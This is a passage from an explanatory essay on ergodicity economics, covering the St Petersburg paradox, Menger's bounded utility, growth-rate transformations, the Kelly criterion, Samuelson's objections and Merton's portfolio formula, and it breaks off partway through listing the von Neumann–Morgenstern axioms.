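The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected the theory in 1814. He calculated the expected change in utility with the price subtracted from every outcome, and credited the method to Bernoulli without mentioning the discrepancy. Peters (2011) finds that nearly everyone since has done the same, so the modern theory is Laplace's version of Bernoulli's idea. Peters also says that tens of thousands of studies should be viewed differently because of the original error, but that is hard to believe if almost all of them used the corrected formula.

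### Must utility be bounded?

The exception that Peters finds is the mathematician Karl Menger, who argued in 1934 that logarithmic utility does not really solve the paradox. One only has to raise the prizes. In Menger's game, a player whose first heads comes on toss n wins enough to multiply their wealth by e to the power 2ⁿ. The logarithm of wealth then rises by 2ⁿ, so the expected gain in utility is:

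½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite again, this time in units of utility. The same construction works for every utility function that rises without limit, because some prize is always large enough to provide the next 2ⁿ units. Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, meaning that it stays below some fixed level however much money a person has. Cramer's cap had been a crude version of this. Leading economists accepted the result, and Paul Samuelson wrote in 1977 that Menger's paper "stands above all criticism". If Menger is right, the logarithm, which has the same mathematical form as Peters's growth criterion, is ruled out as a utility function.

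Peters replies that Menger overlooked the price of a ticket. For a player with $1,000, the four smallest prizes in Menger's game are about $6,400, $54,000, $3 million and $8.9 billion. Paying the whole $1,000 for a ticket is therefore not foolish, because even the smallest prize guarantees a profit. The logarithm of wealth falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero, so a player with logarithmic utility refuses any price that could leave them with nothing, which in this game means $7,389 or more. Since the most such a player would pay is finite, Peters concludes that there is no paradox.

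Varma answers that Menger never claimed anyone would pay an infinite price. He relies on Samuelson's distinction between the most a player would pay for the ticket and the amount the player would need to receive to be just as well off without it. In Menger's game the first amount is finite, as Peters says, but the second is infinite. A person with $1,000 and logarithmic utility would choose Menger's ticket over a guaranteed trillion dollars, or any larger sum, even though the ticket has a 15 in 16 chance of paying $8.9 billion or less.

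Peters has a fair complaint about how economists have retold the argument. Kenneth Arrow, for instance, wrote in his 1951 summary that the player would be willing to pay any finite amount, which is wrong for logarithmic utility. But Varma is right about the theorem. Anyone with an unbounded utility function must prefer some gamble to every certain sum of money, and nothing in Peters's note changes that.

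Peters introduces a variation that makes the difficulty plainer. The prizes are e to the power 2ⁿ in dollars, whatever the player's wealth, so the first three are $7.39, $54.60 and $2,981, and later ones are vastly larger. By the growth criterion, a player with $1,000 should pay all of it for one ticket, despite a three in four chance of being left with less than $55. Menger thought no normal person would do this. Peters accepts that real people would be ill-advised to follow the criterion literally here. It assumes that they can play equivalent games as often as they like, so that growth makes up for any loss, but he describes offers of Menger's kind as once-in-a-lifetime opportunities. The time argument therefore doesn't solve Menger's problem for anyone who plays only once.

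Bounded utility solves the problem, and it follows from the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later gave for expected utility theory if one applies them to gambles with infinitely many prizes. But a person whose utility is close to its ceiling would not risk a small loss for a good chance of a gain, however large the gain. It is also unclear why everything of value should have a ceiling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests days in heaven as a prize that might never lose its appeal.

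Philosophers who reject a ceiling have returned to adjusting the probabilities. In 2014, Nicholas Smith revived Buffon's proposal with a threshold that may differ from one decision to the next, which avoids the trouble with the pack of cards. But Smith argues only that people are allowed to ignore very small probabilities, so somebody who chose not to could still pay a fortune for a ticket without being irrational. In 2013, Lara Buchak proposed giving small probabilities less weight than an ordinary average does, for example by squaring them, so that a 1 in 8 chance counts as 1 in 64. Larger prizes make the sum infinite again, as they did for Bernoulli, so Buchak also has to ignore the smallest probabilities.

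## How does ergodicity economics turn growth into a theory of choice?

Most answers to the St Petersburg paradox keep the expected value and adjust the utilities or probabilities that go into it. Ergodicity economics begins with choices that involve no chance. In an example from Peters, someone chooses between two jobs that are identical except that one pays $12,000 a year and the other pays $2,000 a month. The first payment is larger, but anyone would take the second job because it pays $24,000 a year. The useful quantity to compare is the change in wealth per unit of time, Δx/Δt.

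Now suppose the choice is between two savings accounts, one paying 4% a year and the other 1% a month. Dollars per year no longer work as a measure, because the same account adds more dollars each year as the balance grows. The yearly change in the logarithm of the balance, Δ ln x/Δt, stays the same. It is about 0.039 for the first account and 0.119 for the second, so the second is better.

### Finding the right growth rate

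Peters, in *What's a growth rate, really?*, compares a growth rate to the speed of a clock. Just as a clock is no use if it gradually speeds up or slows down, a growth rate is only useful if it comes out the same whenever one measures it. The change in dollars per year is constant for steady wages but not for compound interest, while the yearly change in the logarithm of wealth is constant for compound interest but not for wages.

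For other kinds of growth, one looks for an increasing function v(x) of wealth x that rises by the same amount in every unit of time. If wealth follows the rule dx = f(x) dt, the function is:

v(x) = ∫ dx / f(x)

This integral is the time the process needs to reach wealth x when it runs at unit speed. For wages, f(x) = 1, so v(x) = x. For compound interest, f(x) = x, so v(x) = ln x.

Peters also works through an intermediate case, in which wealth grows with the square of time, x = (gt)². At unit speed, wealth takes √x units of time to reach x, so v(x) = √x. The table shows the three measures for g = 10.

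| Year | Wealth | Rise in wealth | Rise in its logarithm | Rise in its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | | | |
| 2 | $400 | $300 | 1.39 | 10 |
| 3 | $900 | $500 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 4 | $1,600 | $700 | 0.58 | 10 |

Only the square root rises steadily, and its rise per year recovers the growth rate of 10.

### Adding chance

Peters then adds noise to v rather than to wealth itself. Since v is the quantity that grows steadily, random shocks of a constant typical size leave the character of the growth unchanged:

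dv = g dt + σ dW

With v(x) = x, this is a random walk with a trend. With v(x) = ln x, it is geometric Brownian motion, and g is μ − σ²/2. The growth rate now fluctuates, but the changes in v are ergodic. Peters and Adamou call v the ergodicity transformation.

They also explain why a person should care about it. Suppose someone can put their wealth on either of two random paths. They should prefer the first if, for any degree of certainty short of 100%, there is a waiting time after which the first path will have gained more with at least that certainty. The average gain in dollars per year over a very long time can't rank the paths when wealth compounds upwards, because it grows without limit on both. The paths can instead be compared using an increasing function v of wealth, since more wealth always means more v. If the changes in v are independent and have the same distribution in every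 period, their average over time settles on a constant, which is also their expected value. The path with the higher constant is eventually ahead.

The rule is therefore to choose the option with the highest expected change in v per unit of time. Ergodicity economics still uses expected values, but only for a quantity whose expected value equals the average a single person gets over time.

Dividing by time matters when gambles differ in length. Peters and Gell-Mann observe that both Huygens's rule and Laplace's version of Bernoulli's rule give growth rates when divided by the gamble's duration, a step that followers of Huygens and Laplace usually left out. Suppose one bet gains $5 on average and takes an hour, while another gains $8 and takes two hours. Under additive dynamics, someone who can keep playing either should prefer the first, because it gains $5 an hour on average and the second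 gains $4.

The square root shows how this works for a process that neither adds nor multiplies. Imagine a coin toss that adds 3 to the square root of a player's wealth on heads and takes 2 from it on tails. A player with $100 has a square root of 10, so the toss leaves them with 13² = $169 or 8² = $64, a gain of 69% or a loss of 36%. For a player with $10,000, the same toss leads to $10,609 or $9,604, a gain of about 6% or a loss of about 4%. With 100 times the wealth, the swings in dollars are only about ten times as large. The square root rises by an average of half a point per toss at either level, and that is the growth rate one player gets in the long run. (Close to zero the example needs an extra rule, because the square root of wealth cannot go below zero.)

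In continuous time, squaring v gives the rule for wealth:

dx = (2g√x + σ²) dt + 2σ√x dW

The extra σ² is an Itô correction like the one in geometric Brownian motion, but here it adds to the growth of wealth. Cramer's square-root utility is right for someone whose wealth follows these dynamics, though it is wrong for someone whose wealth compounds.

### Which kinds of wealth have such a function?

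Peters and Adamou answer this for a broad class of random processes named after Itô:

dx = a(x) dt + b(x) dW

Here a(x) is the trend at wealth x and b(x) is the size of the fluctuations there. The transformation has to make the fluctuations equally large at every level of wealth, so its slope must be large where they are small and small where they are large:

v(x) = σ ∫ dx / b(x)

The fluctuations alone therefore determine v, up to a choice of units and starting point. The trend then has to match. With b′(x) for the slope of b, the function exists if and only if there is a constant g such that:

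a(x) = b(x) [g/σ + b′(x)/2]

Apart from the term with b′(x), which is an Itô correction, the condition requires the trend to change with wealth in the same way as the fluctuations do. Geometric Brownian motion satisfies it because both are proportional to wealth.

Many ordinary people's wealth fails this test. Consider an employee who saves a fixed amount w each year and keeps all their savings in shares:

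dx = (w + μx) dt + σx dW

The fluctuations are proportional to wealth, so the only candidate for v is the logarithm. But the logarithm of this person's wealth grows at a rate of w/x + μ − σ²/2, which falls as they get richer because the same yearly saving becomes a smaller share of their wealth. So no function v satisfies the condition. The logarithm becomes a good approximation once the returns on the shares are much larger than the yearly savings, which for many people takes most of a career. Peters expects that fitting v to real financial processes will often give a function between the linear and the logarithmic, but for this employee any such function is also an approximation.

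Peters and Adamou's result also covers only processes whose rules stay the same over time and that move without jumps, which excludes sudden crashes.

### A utility function that circumstances determine

The rule "maximise the expected change in v" has the same form as expected utility theory, with v in place of the utility function u. If u and v differ at most in units and starting point, the two theories recommend the same choices. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles (2023)* describes growth-maximising as expected utility maximisation with a known utility function.

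In expected utility theory, the function belongs to the person, so two people in the same situation can have different ones. In ergodicity economics, it follows from how wealth changes, which a person mostly cannot choose. Many economists reject the comparison because they regard utility as only a summary of a person's choices. Peters and Gell-Mann consider that a weakness, because such a summary only gives back the choices that went into it. A function derived from the way wealth changes could in principle predict choices that nobody has yet observed.

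The isoelastic functions, which economists use constantly, make the difference easier to see:

u(x) = (x^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η)

At η = 1 the utility function becomes the logarithm. Economists interpret the risk-aversion parameter η as a measure of how much a person dislikes risk. For Peters and Adamou, it describes how fast fluctuations in wealth grow with wealth, since the size of the fluctuations, b(x), is proportional to x^η. The fluctuations are a fixed dollar amount when η = 0, grow with the square root of wealth when η = ½, and are a fixed proportion of wealth when η = 1.

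This interpretation becomes strained when η is above 1. With η = 2, the function is 1 − 1/x, which stays below 1 however rich a person gets. If it grew steadily, it would reach 1 in a finite time, at which point wealth would be infinite. Peters and Adamou note that such functions have a ceiling and that one has to adjust their range, but it is hard to imagine real circumstances that this would describe. Someone consistently more cautious than the logarithm implies therefore does not fit easily into the theory.

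Functions that curve the other way are less of a problem. Peters and Adamou work through v(x) = eˣ, which in expected utility theory would describe somebody who likes risk. In the corresponding dynamics, fluctuations shrink as wealth grows. If x is in dollars, a player with $1 wins 31 cents or loses 46 cents on a toss that moves v up or down by 1, while a player with $3 wins or loses only about 5 cents. The bet loses money on average but is neither good nor bad for growth, because a player who climbs to a higher level tends to stay there. Taking risks when poor can therefore maximise growth.

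Peters and Adamou also prove the converse: for every increasing utility function whose inverse is smooth enough, there are wealth dynamics under which it is the right one to use. They suggest that a person's choices reveal which dynamics the person believes they face. This weakens the theory's claim to be more testable than its rival, because a belief inferred from choices can explain any behaviour as easily as a taste can. The theory makes definite predictions only where someone has measured or controlled the dynamics independently.

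Another of their claims goes too far. They write that people who maximise expected utility are guaranteed to lose utility over time, unless their utility function happens to be the ergodicity transformation. The repeated coin toss provides a check if the player may choose what share of their wealth to stake each round:

- A player with linear utility stakes everything and does lose in the long run.
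- A player with square-root utility stakes half, so that each toss multiplies wealth by 1.25 or 0.8. These cancel out, and the long-run growth rate is zero.
- A player with η = 2 stakes about an eighth and grows by about 0.47% a round, compared with 0.62% for the best possible stake.

The last player gets steadily richer, and so gains utility, even though their utility function does not match the dynamics. Such a mismatch reduces growth, but whether it leads to a loss depends on the function and the gamble.

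### Bold in one setting, cautious in another

Suppose a growth-maximiser is offered a bet with even chances of winning $50 or losing some amount. The table shows the largest loss they would accept, depending on their wealth and the dynamics.

| Wealth | Additive, v = x | In between, v = √x | Multiplicative, v = ln x |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50.00 | $39.90 | $33.33 |
| $1,000 | $50.00 | $48.78 | $47.62 |
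| $10,000 | $50.00 | $49.88 | $49.75 |

The top row describes one person in three settings. With $100, this person should accept a bet that wins $50 or loses $40 if the dollar amounts stay the same in every later round, provided they can borrow to get through a run of losses. They should refuse it if the stakes scale with their wealth, and should only just refuse it in the square-root case. An observer might call them brave after the first choice and timid after the second. Peters concludes, "Perhaps people aren't so different, but their circumstances are."

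The last column compares people with different amounts of money under multiplicative dynamics. Somebody with $100 insists on much better odds for a $50 bet than somebody with $10,000, because $50 is a much larger proportion of their money. The richer person decides almost entirely by expected dollars. The theory therefore predicts that the rich will look bolder than the poor when betting the same sum, though not under additive dynamics. This prediction does little to support the theory over its rival, since Bernoulli's logarithm implies the same thing.

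The prediction about settings is more distinctive. If people maximise growth, their utility function should change from a straight line to a logarithm when they move from additive to multiplicative gambles, whereas it should stay the same if caution is a stable trait. Researchers have since tested this in a laboratory experiment in which the same people faced both kinds of gamble.

### What one has to know to use the theory

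Peters and Gell-Mann insist that a gamble is an incomplete problem unless its dynamics are stated, because the dynamics can reverse the decision. They add that people can choose which gamble to play but not how it repeats. Peters and Adamou also assume that the decision-maker knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as is usual in expected utility theory.

In practice the dynamics are uncertain, and experts disagree about what follows from them. In some financial models, prices follow a random clock that runs faster on busy days and slower on quiet ones. Peter Carr and Umberto Cherubini's *Generalized Compounding and Growth Optimal Portfolios* (2020) replaces the logarithm in such models with other functions, including the isoelastic function with η equal to 1 plus the variance of the clock. Cherubini's *Betting Around the Clock Time Change and Long Term Model Risk* (2026)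 applies this to a stock-market example, where the best share of wealth to invest falls from 63.5% to between 37% and 46%, depending on which published estimate of the variance is used.

Peters, in the London Mathematical Laboratory's history of the subject, credits Carr and Cherubini with independently discovering the same generalisation as his own. But his work and theirs seem to answer different questions. Carr and Cherubini take an expected value over all the ways the clock might run, which is the kind of ensemble average Peters objects to. A single investor experiences only one run of the clock. If the returns in successive periods are independent, this investor's growth rate still approaches the average logarithm of the returns, so the logarithm remains the right function over the long run. Cherubini's smaller stakes may be prudent, but they do not maximise one investor's long-run growth.

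The theory also depends on what counts as wealth. Suppose a young graduate has $1,000 in the bank and expects future earnings worth $499,000 today. Offered an even chance of winning $500 or losing a stake, a growth-maximiser with v = ln x would risk at most $333 if only the bank balance counts, but up to $499.50 if future earnings count too, as they would have for Bernoulli. The graduate therefore looks cautious under the first measure and almost indifferent to risk under the second. The dynamics do not determine which measure is right. The right measure probably depends on whether the graduate can borrow against those earnings.

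The time over which one measures growth matters even without risk. *Microfoundations of Discounting* (Adamou, Berman and colleagues, 2019) describes a day labourer, Denise, who chooses one job each evening for the next day. If one job pays $150 for five hours and another pays $200 for eight, Denise should take the $200 job, because she cannot start a second job until the following day. A freelancer who can move straight on to similar work should take the $150 job, which pays $30 an hour instead of $25.

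A long horizon can also lead to odd rankings when the options grow in different ways. Taken literally, Peters and Adamou's criterion ranks $1,000 compounding at a guaranteed 1% a year above saving $50,000 a year out of wages, because the compounding sum is eventually larger. But it takes about 1,100 years to overtake the savings, so over any human lifetime the ranking is reversed. The user has to decide how long a horizon is relevant, because the criterion doesn't specify one.

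A limited horizon can change the best choice under purely multiplicative dynamics too, if investing stops at some level of wealth. *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth* (2026) considers an investor who, on falling to a floor, is left with a smaller fixed sum and can no longer invest. If the investor could hit the floor within the horizon, the best stake is always smaller than the one that maximises growth without a floor. Anyone who overlooked the floor would attribute the smaller stake to risk aversion, although the investor cares only about growth.

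When the dynamics are unknown, one option is to estimate the transformation from data. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) does this for computer programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. The programs played the coin toss with a free choice of stake, starting from 100. After 1,000 rounds, a standard program that learned from its raw winnings had a median of 0.00025 over 100 runs, while one that learned from changes in the logarithm had a median of 5,645. For a third program, the researchers used a single history with full stakes to estimate how the size of the fluctuations depended on the level of winnings, then derived the transformation much as in Peters and Adamou's integral. This program reached a median of 17,517, well short of the roughly 50,000 that staking a quarter of wealth every round would give. The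 method also helped slightly with balancing a pole on a cart. With a simulated robot arm, it was the only version that still worked after the researchers lengthened one of the arm's segments. These are simple tasks, and the method learns a single function of the total reward. In their 2026 overview, Baumann and colleagues note that in more complex environments the right transformation may also vary with the program's situation and its own actions.

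## Is this more than the Kelly criterion, and why did Samuelson reject it?

When gains and losses compound, ergodicity economics recommends maximising the average change in the logarithm of wealth. The rule is much older than ergodicity economics. In his history for the London Mathematical Laboratory, Peters goes back to the mathematician William Allen Whitworth, who showed in 1870 that someone who keeps staking a tenth of their money on a fair coin loses about 0.5% a round in the long run.

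The usual name for the rule, the Kelly criterion, comes from John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who hears the results of baseball games over a private wire while he can still bet on them at even odds. The wire is noisy and gives the right result with probability q. Staking everything on each game maximises the gambler's expected wealth, but he goes broke the first time the wire is wrong. If he stakes a fraction f of his money each time, his long-run growth rate is:

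q ln(1 + f) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f)

This is highest at f = 2q − 1. With a wire that is right 60% of the time, he should stake 20%, and his money grows by about 2% a bet. If he staked everything on each bet, his expected wealth after ten bets would be 6.2 times the starting sum, but he would have a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing.

Kelly insisted that the logarithm comes from compounding, not from how the gambler values money. He then considered a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He concluded that this gambler should maximise the expected value of each bet. Kelly therefore already had the two main cases of ergodicity economics, multiplicative and additive, and derived both from what happens in the long run.

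Henry Latané reached the same rule from finance. His doctoral thesis, *Rational Decision Making in Portfolio Management* (1957), which led to a journal article in 1959, argued that an investor who reinvests everything should choose the strategy with the best chance of leaving him richer than any other given strategy would. In one example, a gambler must put all his money on tickets of one colour for a long series of coin tosses. Each dollar on blue returns $2.25 on heads and $0.50 on tails, and each dollar on green returns $1.75 or $0.75. Blue has the higher expected return, $1.375 against $1.25, but in the long run money on green grows by 14.6% a toss and money on blue by only 6.1%. After 100 tosses, a gambler who chose green has a 99% chance of being ahead of one who chose blue.

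### What Breiman proved

Kelly compared only gamblers who bet the same fractions every time. In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman allowed the stakes to depend on everything that had happened so far. He considered independent rounds of the same game and compared the strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth with any other. In each round, the other strategy falls short of the maximum expected growth by some amount. If these shortfalls add up without limit, the growth-maximiser's wealth divided by the other strategy's goes to infinity with probability one, so the chance that the growth-maximiser is ahead approaches one.

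The theorem's condition about shortfalls excludes someone who bets too little for a thousand rounds and then switches to the best stake, because they remain behind by only a finite factor. Breiman also proved that the growth-maximiser reaches very large targets in the fewest rounds on average.

The mathematician Edward Thorp used the Kelly criterion to size his blackjack bets. In a later survey, he recalls that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, introduced him to Kelly's paper in 1960, just after Thorp had worked out how to beat casinos at the game by counting cards. He published the criterion in *Beat the Dealer* (1962). In *Portfolio Choice and the Kelly Criterion* (1971), Thorp reports that an institutional investor who followed the criterion outperformed all of the roughly 400 mutual funds in a standard guide in 1970, though a single year is weak evidence.

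### The best stake in the coin toss

Suppose a player in the repeated coin toss stakes a share f of their wealth each round and keeps the rest. Heads multiplies their wealth by 1 + 0.5f and tails by 1 − 0.4f, so the time-average growth rate is:

½ ln(1 + 0.5f) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4f)

At the best stake, a slightly larger f adds as much growth on heads as it costs on tails:

0.5 / (1 + 0.5f) = 0.4 / (1 − 0.4f)

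This gives f = 0.25. Heads then multiplies wealth by 1.125 and tails by 0.9, so one of each multiplies it by 1.0125, a gain of about 0.62% a round. A larger stake raises expected wealth but lowers the growth rate, which reaches zero at a stake of half the player's wealth. A player who always stakes more than half eventually loses nearly everything.

Now suppose that the player wants to maximise the expected utility of their wealth after T rounds, using an isoelastic function with risk-aversion parameter η. Final wealth is the starting sum multiplied by T independent factors. The expected value of wealth to the power 1 − η is therefore a product of T terms, one for each round, and the player can choose the best stake for each round separately. The answer is the same for one round or a thousand:

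(1 + 0.5f) / (1 − 0.4f) = 1.25^(1/η)

With η = 1 this gives 25% again, because the logarithm is both the growth criterion and a utility function. With η = 2 it gives about 12.5%. When η is close to 0 the formula gives more than 100%, so a player who cannot borrow stakes everything. The table shows how each player fares over 1,000 rounds, with wealth as a multiple of the starting sum.

| Share staked | Best for | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of ending with a loss |
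|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | η = 0 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 99.99% |
| 25% | η = 1 | 248,000 | 498 | 4% |
| 12.5% | η = 2 | 498 | 105 | 0.4% |

### Why ending ahead is not enough

The economist Paul Samuelson argued against the growth rule for decades and, according to Peters's history, called Kelly's work "a complete swindle". He did not dispute Breiman's theorem. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), written in words of one syllable, he grants that the growth-maximiser will beat him "with odds that go to one as N soars", where N is the number of plays. He objects that this gives him no reason to change his own stake.

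The players in the table show why. A player who stakes 25% has a 62% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 12.5% after 100 rounds, an 80% chance after 1,000 and a 99.7% chance after 10,000. But for someone with η = 2, staking 12.5% for 1,000 rounds is as good as a guaranteed 22-fold gain, while staking 25% is exactly as good as not playing at all.

That remains true over any number of rounds. With η = 2, the better strategy is the one with the lower expected value of 1/wealth at the end of the game. Each round at 25% multiplies 1/wealth by either 1/1.125 ≈ 0.889 or 1/0.9 ≈ 1.111, which average exactly 1. However long the game, the few players who lose nearly everything raise the expected value as much as the many who get rich lower it. So a strategy can be almost certain to make this person richer and still be no better, by their own standards, than not playing.

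Samuelson made the point with a more extreme gamble in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing or Gambling* (1971). As the teaching site Fight Finance describes it, each dollar returns either $2.70 or $0.30 with equal probability. The expected gain is 50% a round, yet an investor who always bets everything loses 10% a round in the long run. An investor who cares only about expected money would still bet everything each round.

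### One bet or a hundred

Samuelson's objection began with a bet he offered colleagues at lunch, which he describes in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). They would win $200 or lose $100 on a coin toss. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. The chance of losing money overall on a hundred bets is only about 1 in 2,300.

Samuelson proved that an expected-utility maximiser cannot reason this way if he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth the series could bring him to. Whatever happens in the first 99 bets, he would rather skip the last one, so 100 bets are worse for him than 99. By the same argument, 99 are worse than 98, and so on down to not betting at all. To reduce his risk, the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would have divided the original risk into small pieces instead of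 adding 99 more risks of the same size.

The proof is sound, but its condition is very demanding. A person with logarithmic utility would refuse this bet only if they had less than $200, and a person with η = 2 only if they had less than $400. Someone with ordinary savings who would refuse it now, and still refuse it after winning or losing thousands of dollars, is far more cautious than economists' usual utility functions imply. The colleague may have had other reasons for refusing a single bet, which a hundred bets would have removed. The stakes are also fixed sums that don't compound, so a growth-maximiser who expected to meet the same bet repeatedly would accept it the first time.

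Samuelson also attacked the idea of always choosing the option more likely to leave one better off, because such choices can be circular. Thorp illustrates this with three dice. Die A has a 3 on every face, die B has four 4s and two 1s, and die C has two 5s and four 2s. B beats A two times out of three, C beats B five times out of nine, and A beats C two times out of three.

### A second shortcut

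Some writers accepted this but hoped for another simplification, which Merton and Samuelson (1974) showed also fails in *Fallacy of the log-normal approximation to optimal portfolio decision-making over many periods*. Over many rounds, the logarithm of wealth comes to follow a bell curve, by the central limit theorem, so these writers thought an investor with any utility function could choose by looking only at the mean and variance of that logarithm.

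The bell curve describes typical histories well, but expected utility can depend on extreme ones, where the fit is poor. For a player who stakes everything on the coin toss for 1,000 rounds, the approximation gives an expected wealth more than 30 times too high. The error grows with every round, even though the curve's fit to the middle of the distribution improves.

### What the growth side can answer

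Thorp accepts that maximising growth does not maximise expected utility for every utility function, and he found few people who had claimed in print that it did. He names Latané, who had qualified the claim, and Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. Kelly had conceded in 1956 that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune.

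Thorp defends the Kelly criterion by arguing that growth is a goal in its own right. He considers it suitable for most institutions, and for wealthy families who spend little of what they have. This goal also doesn't rank strategies in a circle. If one strategy is certain to overtake a second in the long run, and the second a third, then the first is certain to overtake the third. Over a finite time this holds approximately. If the first has a 99% chance of beating the second, and the second a 99% chance of beating the third, then the first has at least a 98% chance of beating the third.

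A deeper reply is that expected utility can depend on histories no one will ever experience. When players stake everything for 1,000 rounds, about half of their expected wealth comes from outcomes that fewer than one player in 10⁴² reaches, and no group of people could ever be large enough to include such a player. Peters makes a similar point in answering the complaint that time averages assume an infinite future. He argues that a person's future is finite but can be long, whereas an expected value assumes infinitely many copies of a person who exists only once.

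This argument is persuasive against players who want to stake more than the growth-maximising share, because they take more risk for less growth. It is much weaker against cautious players. Someone with η = 2 refuses to stake 25% for 1,000 rounds mainly because of histories with about 444 heads or fewer, which happen to roughly one player in 4,500 and leave that player with less than 0.2% of the starting sum. Many people insure against disasters no more likely than that. Samuelson's reply to anyone who rounds such probabilities down to zero was "Epsilon ain't zero". Breiman's theorem establishes only how rare these histories are, so it cannot settle whether to ignore them.

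In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth investing* (2016), William Ziemba, who has advised investors on the Kelly criterion, considers Samuelson's points theoretically correct but still finds the criterion valuable. He reports a simulation of 1,000 gamblers who each start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, all with an expected profit of 14%. With the full Kelly stake, the median gambler finishes with $17,269 and 166 multiply their money more than a hundredfold, but 130 fail to make a profit and one is left with $18. With half the Kelly stake, the median is $8,043 and only one gambler gains more than a hundredfold, but only 46 fail to make a profit and the worst result is $145.

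### How much to hold in shares

The same disagreement leads to two formulas for investing. Suppose the price of a share index follows geometric Brownian motion with drift μ and volatility σ, and a safe asset pays a rate r. An investor keeps a fixed proportion θ of their wealth x in shares and the rest in the safe asset:

dx = x[(r + (μ − r)θ) dt + σθ dW]

Itô's correction is now σ²θ²/2, so the long-run growth rate is:

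r + (μ − r)θ − σ²θ²/2

The return on the shares rises in proportion to θ, while the correction rises with its square. The two balance at the growth-maximising share:

θ = (μ − r)/σ²

Toda derives this alongside the answer from expected utility theory. After a time T, the logarithm of wealth follows a bell curve whose mean is the growth rate times T and whose variance is σ²θ²T. For isoelastic utility, the expected value of x to the power 1 − η is then the exponential of (1 − η) times the mean plus (1 − η)²/2 times the variance. Taking the logarithm and dividing by (1 − η)T leaves the quantity that the investor maximises:

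r + (μ − r)θ − ησ²θ²/2

It differs from the growth rate only in the factor η in the last term, so the best proportion is:

θ = (μ − r)/(ησ²)

The horizon T has dropped out, as the number of rounds did in the coin toss. Robert Merton found this solution in 1969 in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection Under Uncertainty*.

With a drift of 7%, a safe rate of 2% and a volatility of 20%, the growth-maximiser holds 125% of their wealth in shares, borrowing 25 cents for every dollar they own. An investor with η = 2 holds 62.5%, half the Kelly stake, and gets three quarters of the extra growth that the growth-maximiser earns over the safe rate, with half the volatility. The growth-maximiser has only a 63% chance of being ahead of this investor after thirty years, and it takes nearly 700 years for that chance to reach 95%. Aucamp (1993), in *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*,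 likewise finds that the long run can be very long when investments are risky.

Even an investor who cares only about growth has a reason to hold less in shares than the formula recommends, because nobody knows μ precisely. At a volatility of 20%, an estimate of μ from a century of returns has a standard error of two percentage points. If the true drift were 4.5% rather than 7%, holding 125% in shares would be twice the right amount, and the investor's wealth would grow no faster than the safe asset. Holding no shares would be an equally large error in the other direction, but it would give the same growth without any risk.

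### What ergodicity economics adds

Peters acknowledges in his 2019 article that gamblers know the rule as Kelly's criterion, and he calls framing it as a question of ergodicity his "modest contribution". Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard the programme as "traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification". That seems right for wealth that compounds, because Peters's approach gives the same stake in the coin toss and the same share of wealth to hold in stocks as the Kelly criterion.

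The programme goes further than Kelly by deriving a rule for other dynamics. Meder, Rabe, Morville and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, describe it as a generalisation of the Kelly criterion to a larger class of problems. The extension is limited because the ergodicity transformation does not exist for many ordinary kinds of wealth, such as savings that grow from both wages and investments.

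A bigger change is that ergodicity economics uses the rule to predict what people do. Thorp presented it as advice for people who want growth, and said that much of the misunderstanding came from readers who took it as a description or prediction of behaviour. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Peters, say in their *Reply* to Ford and Kay that the predictions of ergodicity economics differ from those of expected utility theory and explain the results of recent laboratory experiments. If people's caution does change with the dynamics they face, that is a discovery about behaviour that neither Kelly nor Thorp made.

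As advice, however, the programme does not answer Samuelson's objection. Toda observes that the objection is unconvincing to anyone who rejects expected utility theory. But calling the growth rate a time average does not give a cautious player a reason to disregard the histories in which they lose nearly everything. Peters answers that the burden of proof lies with whoever uses an expected value, who must show that it equals the time average or that many copies of the system exist. This argument would be strong if expected utility theory used the expected value to forecast what happens to one person over time.

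## Does expected utility theory assume ergodicity?

Peters argues that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity and that economists have not noticed. Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, quotes his explanation from the 2019 article. Peters writes that by maximising an expected value, the theory treats people as if they could meet and trade with copies of themselves, "effectively in parallel universes". In his account, the expected value of a non-ergodic quantity corresponds physically to "pooling and sharing among many entities". In the repeated coin toss, a very large group that shared its winnings after every round would grow richer by about 5% a round, but a lone player cannot share in this way.

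Peters and Gell-Mann accept only two reasons for using an expected value. Either the person belongs to a large group that shares its resources, or the quantity is ergodic, so that its expected value matches what will happen to the person over time. Expected utility theory is about individuals, so on their view only ergodicity could justify its use of expected values. But economists have a third reason for using them, so the argument fails.

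Expected utility theory could assume nothing about ergodicity even if economists often ignore how wealth changes over time and nobody can explain why people have the utility functions they have. The published replies refute the claim about ergodicity, but they are less effective against the complaints about time and unexplained utility functions.

### Where the expected value comes from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern published the standard argument for expected utility in 1944. It concerns a person's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of prizes with a probability for each. In its modern form it has four axioms:

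- The person can compare any two lotteries, and either prefers one or finds them equally good.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- If they prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to them as B. (Economists call this continuity.)
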